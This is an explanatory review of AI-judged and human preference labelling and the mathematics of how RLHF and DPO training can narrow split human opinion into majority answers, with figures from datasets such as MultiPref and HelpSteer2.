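# Does AI-judged preference data preserve or erase the spread of human opinion?

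## How people and AI judges label preference data, and what can count as spread

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data late in training, once a model can write fluently, to steer it towards answers that people want. At first people made all the judgments. Since about 2022 developers have also used judgments from other language models, which are faster and cheaper. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a dataset labelled by models may not reflect that disagreement. Checking whether it does requires knowing how the labels are produced and deciding which features of a dataset count as disagreement.

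### From preference pairs to a trained model

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better or the two as tied. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer.

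To make such pairs, developers sample answers from one or more models and show them to an annotator, the person who labels them. Some projects score several candidates first and pair the best with a worse one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Annotators often use a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. With either scale, developers often reduce the rating to a single winner before training.

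When several people judge the same pair, developers must also decide how to combine their judgments. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as a separate step, where developers can pass on either the winner or the percentage of people who chose each response. A label that records only the winner is called hard, and one that gives a probability for each verdict is called soft.

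The usual way to train on the pairs starts with a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a score instead of text. It is trained to score each preferred answer above the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

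Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Under both methods, annotators influence the finished model only through their labels.

### How an AI judge produces a label

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a human annotator. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI judges to preference training. The team at Anthropic wanted an assistant that avoids harmful answers without using any human labels for harm, so they instead wrote 16 principles, part of what they called a constitution. For each of 182,831 prompts, one model produced two answers. A second model then received the conversation, one randomly chosen principle, and the answers as options (A) and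 (B) of a multiple-choice question. One principle asked which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The team took the probabilities that the second model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next word, rescaled them to add up to one, and used them as a soft label. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

Training on such labels became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared it directly with training on human labels. Their prompt had four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They normalised the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" into a label such as 0.6 to 0.4. Human evaluators liked the resulting models about equally well. The model trained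 on AI labels won 50% of head-to-head comparisons on summarisation and 52% on helpful dialogue, and the team estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. These win rates measure the quality of answers, so they don't show whether the AI labels held the same range of opinion as the human ones. The prompt also had no token for a tie.

Anyone who builds an AI judge has to settle several details, and each can alter how divided the data look.

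Drawing a principle at random varies the criteria somewhat, and Bai and colleagues found that it made the trained preference model more robust. But this variation comes from the wording of instructions that one research team chose, in what it described as a fairly ad hoc way, and does not represent a range of people.

An AI judge can compare two answers and pick one or declare a tie, or it can grade a single answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe both formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The choice of format has a large effect on how many pairs tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs both ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly and could declare a tie, only 3.9% did.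 Most of the scoring ties came from how the model used the scale, since it gave only about 20 distinct scores in the wider experiment. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels had a winner, direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and its pick matched the reference label 78.5% of the time.

Pairwise comparison has problems too. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and struggled to recognise the ties that people saw. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that judges are also easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. Irrelevant features that the judge favoured flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, against 9% of absolute scores. A tie rate therefore depends on both the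 judge and its prompt, and it can change even when people's opinions have not.

AI judges tend to favour an answer because of whether it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 returned a consistent verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. Their cautious remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie whenever the verdict changed. Such a tie shows that the judge was inconsistent, and it may be recorded even when no human annotator was indifferent between the answers. Lee and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from both orders, which can make preferences look divided. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, answer A receives 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an even average of 0.5. The smallest model Lee and colleagues tested preferred the same position in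 both orders on 56% of examples, and the largest did so on 18%.

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, which record the judge's probability for each option, than from hard labels, which record only its choice. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually settled on one option, and the probabilities went to nearly 0% or 100%. They then forced every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which made the trained model's answers less extreme. A reader who didn't know this might take every pair for a close call, including pairs on which everyone would have agreed.

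Even an unaltered probability may not show how divided people are. Bai and colleagues reported that their judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely to be right were right about 70% of the time. They tested this on questions for which researchers had chosen the better answer in advance. Landesberg found that GPT-5's token probabilities were off by 0.27 on average, and that asking the model to state a probability in its reply cut the error to 0.12. Neither test compared the judge's probability with the share of people who prefer an answer. A label of 0.6 might mean that 60% of people would choose A, or that the judge puts a 60% probability on an answer that everyone would choose.

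### Four things that look alike in a dataset

A near-even label or a mixed vote may come from disagreement between people, one person's inconsistency, error, or indifference. Only disagreement between people counts as spread of opinion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets with several annotators per pair. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators who like detail and annotators who like brevity will disagree here without anyone having made a mistake. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. A common name for such differences is human label variation, the term used in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), but it is broader than spread because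 it also includes a single annotator's uncertainty.

People often contradict their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. This is a small sample, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same inconsistency in larger datasets that use 100-point ratings. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which doesn't seem to express any opinion.

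A single round of votes can't show whether annotators are inconsistent or divided. If 100 people each lean weakly towards A and pick it 65% of the time, they produce about 65 votes to 35. A group in which 65 people always pick A and 35 always pick B produces the same split. In a second round, everyone in the divided group would repeat their choice, but only about 54.5% of the inconsistent group would (0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545). Most preference datasets have no second round, so some of their apparent spread is probably inconsistency. Simply removing inconsistent annotators is not a safe fix, because it can also remove a difference of opinion. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, less consistent annotators also gave lower ratings for harm, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

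Error means a label given for an invalid reason. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, list sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces as causes. Better training or clearer guidelines can reduce error but should not reduce real disagreement. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent and careful while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instructions in such a case before treating the votes as a clash of values.

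Indifference describes one person's view that neither answer is better. Xu and colleagues point out that if every annotator calls a tie, the group is unanimous. Common ways of storing ties hide this agreement. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study in which people compared short video clips, recorded a verdict of "equally good" as half a vote for each clip. A hundred indifferent people would leave the same record as fifty who favour one clip and fifty who favour the other. The study left out of its database any pairs that a person felt unable to compare. Forms without a tie option lose the information even earlier, because an indifferent annotator has to pick a side.

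### Measuring what a label keeps

Suppose 100 people who understand the task and hold settled views label one preference pair, and 55 prefer answer A, 30 prefer B and 15 call a tie. The human label distribution for the pair is then 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. This is a split pair because a substantial share of people chose each answer.

Entropy measures how widely the verdicts scatter. With p standing for the share of each verdict, it is

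H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and reaches about 1.58 bits when three verdicts are equally common. Here the terms are 0.474 for A, 0.521 for B and 0.411 for the ties, which add up to about 1.41 bits.

Total variation distance measures how far one distribution lies from another. For a human distribution p and a label distribution q it is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

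The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and it equals the share of people who would have to change their verdict for the two to match. The single label "A" puts everything on one verdict and leaves out the 45 people who did not choose A, so its distance from the people's distribution is ½ (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45.

| Record of the pair | A | B | Tie | Entropy (bits) | Distance from the people |
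|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Hard label "A" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Soft label, no tie option | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Soft label, A and B exchanged | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

Two measures are needed because a label can have exactly the right entropy and still assign the majority to the wrong answer, as in the last row. The row above it shows the limit of a judge that can only output "1" or "2". However well the judge estimates the balance between A and B, it cannot come closer to the human distribution than 0.15, the share of people who called a tie.

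A single human annotator also gives a hard label with zero entropy, so the difference from an AI judge appears only over many pairs. If developers pick a different person at random for each of a thousand pairs with this same division, about 550 labels will favour A, 300 will favour B and 150 will be ties. A judge that always picks the majority answer will choose A for all thousand pairs.

The standard test of a judge is agreement with human labels. Measured against the majority verdict, that judge scores 100%, even though the dataset it produces contains no minority votes. A second judge that drew its verdicts at random in the human proportions would reproduce the spread but score 55%. The first judge also scores higher when the comparison is with one randomly chosen person, agreeing 55% of the time, while the second agrees 41.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²). Selecting between them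 by agreement therefore means choosing the judge that erases the minority.

Published agreement figures are therefore weak evidence about spread. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people match each other, but a judge could reach that level whether or not its labels recorded dissent. Lee and colleagues reported 78% agreement for their best judge on summarisation. Before measuring agreement, they converted each soft label into a single winner, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. Their summarisation test set also kept only comparisons in which the human annotator had expressed high confidence.

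Coyne objects on principle to using agreement as a check when annotators represent a population, because people in a population don't have to agree. Agreement is a sensible check when annotators are all trying to match one standard, such as a fact or the designers' own policy. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between a model's distribution of outputs and the distribution of human responses. The same comparison works for labels, but it requires several human verdicts on each pair. They report that the major public preference datasets provide only one verdict per pair, either from a single annotator or from votes that have already been merged.

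## What happens mathematically to a split vote in training

Training can lose the split in a vote when developers fit a reward model to the labels, or when they tune the language model to earn high scores from that reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B.

### From votes to a reward gap

With r for an answer's score, the Bradley-Terry model is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

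The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. As Liu and colleagues point out, only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Fitting the model means finding the gap that makes the observed labels most probable. If a share p of the labels favours A, and the model gives A a probability P, the quantity to maximise is

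p log P + (1 − p) log(1 − P)

It peaks at P = p, which corresponds to a gap of

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

For a 60/40 split, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Putting 0.405 back into the first formula gives 60%, so the reward model has kept the split.

A reward model can learn a split vote even with one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers A. If 60% of people prefer A and a different person labels each pair, the labels across many similar pairs divide about 60 to 40. A reward model that treats these pairs alike cannot match every label, so the reward gap between A and B settles near 0.405, the natural log of 60/40.

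The model does have to pool the pairs, though, because if it can memorise each one separately, every pair looks like a unanimous vote of one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise with a handful of labels per pair. When 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all pick A 51% of the time (0.8³). How well real reward models pool has to be measured. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond the Binary* that one model's scores tracked people's preferences less closely on prompts with several acceptable answers.

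Suppose that every label records the majority's choice. Then p = 1 and the formula has no finite answer, because a larger gap always makes the labels more probable. A judge that always picks A has the same effect. A 60/40 pair and a 95/5 pair then have identical labels, so no later step in training can distinguish them.

Majority voting among people shrinks the minority's share of the labels as the panel grows. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a panel of three randomly drawn voters picks A 64.8% of the time. A panel of five picks A 68.3% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time, which nearly removes the minority from the data.

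In practice developers keep the gap finite by stopping training early or by penalising large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a version of the penalty that adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss. If λ = 0.01 and every label favours A, the gap stops at about 3.9, which corresponds to a 98% preference for A. That figure depends only on λ, so it would be the same whether 60% or 95% of people had preferred A.

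Soft labels keep the gap from growing without limit. If a label gives A a probability of q, the gap settles at log(q/(1 − q)), so a judge that assigns 0.6 to the 60/40 pair reproduces the human result exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted every label to between 40% and 60%, which in effect capped the gap at 0.405.

The formula has no term for ties. For the earlier pair, with 55% for A, 30% for B and 15% ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives a gap of 0.51, and dropping the ties gives 0.61.

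### From the gap to the tuned model

The next step tunes the language model to maximise the average reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, usually the same model before tuning. The best solution has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO, which skips the reward model, has the same solution whenever a finite best-fitting reward exists.

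For two answers, substituting the fitted gap gives the odds of A against B:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of people prefer answer A and the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model reproduces the 60/40 split at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, about 57.7, and the tuned model gives answer A 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

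| People who prefer A | Fitted gap | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| Every label says A | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows assume perfectly honest labels. The whole table also assumes that the rewards fit the votes exactly and that training reaches the best solution, but real training usually falls short of both. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The percentages therefore describe the result that training moves toward and don't predict what any particular model will do.

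GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this narrowing happens even when the optimiser works correctly, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. They also cover equal rewards, which a perfectly even vote produces. Tuning then leaves the two answers in the reference model's ratio. If that ratio was 90 to 10, it stays 90 to 10, even though people were evenly split.

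Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Both accounts fit the same formula. With no penalty, the model would give only the top-scoring answer. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, reduces the majority's advantage but also makes the model's answers more like the reference model's. Slocum and colleagues object that one number controls both effects.

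Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A 14% of the time, which overstates the minority view. At β = 0.1, it gives A 87% of the time, which overstates the majority view.

Constant labels are especially damaging under DPO. Because they imply an infinite score gap, the best solution never gives answer B, however large the penalty β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with three possible answers, comparing each pair once and training for 18,000 steps. DPO always converged on the answer that had won its comparisons, at every β they tried. They argue that ordinary RLHF is less prone to this problem because reward models tend to underfit, which keeps the scores finite.

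Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. If two answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1, a unanimous vote for A trains the model to give A 62% of the time, and a 60/40 vote trains it to give A 52.5% of the time. IPO therefore prevents a unanimous vote from pushing A's share to 100%, but it doesn't reproduce the human proportions and cannot recover a minority opinion that the labels left out.

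### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. They begin with a 51/49 split and no penalty. Even if the reward model records the split perfectly, the language model gets the most reward by always giving the answer with the slightly higher score.

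Adding the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem if the reference model strongly favors one answer. At β = 1, the tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another are the reward model's odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model never gives one of the answers, the tuned model won't either, whatever the reward. Xiao and colleagues tested how common such strong preferences are by sampling two answers to each prompt from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly.

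That result is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word-pieces, so a long answer is nearly always far less probable than a short one. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest length as a possible cause. People can also word the same view in thousands of ways, so a model can express a view often even if any one wording has a tiny probability.

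Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each answer. Averaged over answers, this bonus is the entropy of the model's output, so the model earns reward both for popular answers and for variety. The two balance exactly. If x is A's share of the outputs, training maximises

0.405x − x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

and the maximum lies where log(x/(1 − x)) = 0.405, at x = 0.6. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only regulariser of its kind that returns the reward model's proportions, apart from added terms that don't affect the solution.

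The proof assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over answers, that training finds the best possible solution, and that the rewards follow a Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several answers. Even then, a language model that matches the reward model matches people's preferences only if the reward model has learned them correctly. If the labels came from a judge that always picks A, preference matching would train the language model to always answer A.

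The method also failed when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly. The number of possible texts is enormous, nearly all of them are nonsense, and the entropy bonus gives each some probability. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable and usually more natural, rose for OPT-1.3B from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344. Xiao and colleagues then limited the entropy bonus to answers that have a reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

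This conditional version brought the tuned model's preferences closer to the reward model's on sampled pairs, reducing the divergence between them from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the same Llama-2-7B comparison, however, the model's answers became less varied overall, with their entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the outputs with a distribution of human votes.

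Slocum and colleagues take a more general approach, with one coefficient, α, for entropy and another, β, for closeness to the reference model. The solution becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

where p is the share of people who prefer y. Setting α = 1 restores the human proportions, weighted by the reference model, and also setting β = 0 gives preference matching. In their experiments the best results came from values between standard training and α = 1. They suggest that noise may be one reason. If some of the disagreement in a dataset is error, favouring the majority helps to filter it out.

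When the disagreement is real, matching the vote satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority answer. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference. Because matching satisfies fewer people, the case for it on those prompts is that it represents people's views.

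### What honest labels leave out

A vote shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Suppose that 51 people would each gain 1 point from getting A instead of B, that 49 would each lose 10 points, and that everybody always picks their favourite. The labels split 51 to 49, and the reward model scores A slightly higher. Yet B is better by 4.39 points per person on average. The labels would be the same if the 51 were the ones who cared strongly.

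Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their honest feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly but does serious harm to the students who need the grant to afford college.

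Inconsistent choices can reveal some of the missing information about how strongly people feel. People who barely prefer A will sometimes pick B, while people who strongly prefer B will hardly ever pick A. If each of the 100 people chose according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, A would receive only 37% of the votes and B would rightly win. But once someone always picks the same option, a stronger preference can't change their votes, so votes still understate very strong preferences.

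Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which that understatement changes the result. Three equally large groups rate summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

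Medium has the lowest average, but when people vote according to the Bradley-Terry model, it beats short and long by 50.3% to 49.7% each. Training therefore ranks medium first, though no group strongly wants it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that whenever people differ and the model has no information about who they are, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. With two answers, this is the majority vote, but with more, the ranking depends on which alternatives developers put into the dataset. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

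They found the same sensitivity with real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda count ranked "Not too likely" first, though it was each group's second or third choice, while "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Changing the mix of alternatives by a total variation distance of 0.2 changed the Borda count winner.

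Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a varied population should instead maximise the average reward across people. They require that every set of individual rewards consistent with people's choices lead to the same ranking, and prove that only weighted sums of those rewards meet this requirement. Equal weights give the average. The requirement rules out maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, for example, because choices reveal the differences between the rewards one person assigns to different options, but not whether that person is better or worse off than somebody else. This suggests that such a goal is ill-defined given choice data, but it doesn't show that protecting the worst-off is a bad aim.

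They also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it has. This is true even with just two answers and two types of people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports a related bound for datasets with one comparison per annotator. For any training rule, there is some population where it falls short of the best achievable welfare, and the worst-case shortfall grows as people's choices become more consistent.

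If developers know which pairs of labels came from the same person, they can estimate how much people's rewards vary and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of person labels every pair, one method can find the right answer with enough data. However, it can use only the comparisons on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use the rest. Using them requires training a separate reward model for each type. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that developers who can weight individual annotators' labels can reach any weighted average of their preferences, but with anonymous labels they can reach at most one result, whichever questions they ask.

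*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that anonymous choices are enough to estimate the average preference if developers also record how long each choice took. The proof uses a standard model of decision-making in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and it assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Learning a range of scores for each answer doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread.

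The earlier example of 100 people showed that one round of votes cannot separate a divided group from an inconsistent one. Indifference can also produce the same result. If 20 people firmly prefer A and the other 80 see no difference and guess, the vote is again 60/40 and the reward gap is again 0.405. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices between two answers reveal only the net balance between them.

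Saravanan and colleagues recommend telling these cases apart by asking some annotators the same question twice and letting annotators decline to choose. With a 60/40 vote, two labels from different people disagree 48% of the time in every case. Two labels from the same person never disagree if the group is firmly divided, but they disagree 48% of the time if everyone wavers equally and 40% of the time if 80 people are guessing. The option to decline reveals the 80 indifferent people directly. Both methods require more from annotators, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that platforms may struggle to get repeated comparisons from any one user.

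### Where the judge's behaviour enters

The derivations start from a given set of labels, so researchers still have to measure how an AI judge labels pairs that divide people. If a judge picks the A-like answer on a share q of similar pairs, the fitted gap is log(q/(1 − q)), whatever people think. A judge that picks A on 90% of pairs where 60% of people would do so produces a gap of 2.2, while people's own labels would produce a gap of 0.405. If the order of the answers is randomised, a judge that always picks the first one produces a gap of zero.

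How much a constant judge changes the finished model depends on the penalty β. At β = 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time if the labels record the split, and 100% of the time if they always favour A. At β = 0.1 the figures are 98.3% and 100%, because optimisation removes most of the minority's share even when the labels record it. Two finished models can therefore look almost alike even if only one was trained on labels that preserved the split, so researchers have to examine the labels as well as the outputs. The difference is much larger if the judge consistently sides with the minority, because the model then never gives answer A, which most people prefer.

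## Split votes and ties in published preference datasets

Most public preference datasets publish one verdict per pair, so only a few show how often people disagree. The main exceptions are MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues studied both and released their individual labels with help from the datasets' creators. Together with smaller studies, these datasets provide a human baseline for measuring how much disagreement an AI judge loses. They also show how much disagreement projects with human annotators discard.

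### How often people split

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Annotators could call a tie or mark one answer as slightly or clearly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored the helpfulness of each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get preferences, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

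One analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. This definition covers 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Under a stricter definition, where each answer must have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the shares are 11% and 15%. MultiPref has the higher share of split pairs under the first definition and HelpSteer2 under the second, so none of these percentages is a general rate of human disagreement.

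Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They use a weighted version that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so on a five-point scale, two people who clearly prefer opposite answers count sixteen times as heavily as two people one step apart. Kappa is low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

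Inconsistent votes can inflate these counts. Suppose everyone prefers answer A, but each person picks B by mistake 10% of the time. About 34% of four-person panels would include at least one vote for B. Requiring one significant preference removes some of these cases. The stricter count removes more because two people would have to make clear choices in opposite directions.

Using expert annotators does not eliminate disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts judging a MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha also compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs are probably easier. Across the whole dataset, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two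 models differed widely in quality as when they were close.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of split votes from 100 randomly chosen split pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
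|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

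Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. One underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings. Refusals matter much more in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

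The last row covers false statements and garbled text in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. It does not measure how often annotators made mistakes, and no category covers careless clicks. The researchers assigned causes by reading the pairs afterwards. Their figures are good evidence that most split pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence of why any particular person voted as they did.

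### How human datasets lose disagreement before release

MultiPref's official binary labels give only the majority's choice, so they don't show how the votes split. HelpSteer2 originally contained combined scores for each answer and did not identify individual annotators. Its creators also removed items with high disagreement, leaving about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues later studied. The removed pairs are the ones that would show whether an AI judge preserves a divided vote.

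Merging labels often leaves model rankings unchanged. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref once with expert labels and once with crowd labels, and got the same order because the differences on individual pairs averaged out. But Jha estimates that changing the annotators would move at least one model in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings. Training uses the labels pair by pair, so it is still affected by differences that average out in a ranking.

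Many projects collect only one person's judgment of each pair. In PRISM, each conversation has one participant, so no two people judge the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used a dataset in which most comparisons had a single annotator, and had to discard those to estimate how votes divided. *ResponseRank* kept one randomly chosen MultiPref label out of four to imitate ordinary data collection. Random single labels still preserve the spread across many similar pairs, as the earlier mathematics showed, but they can't be used to identify which pairs are split.

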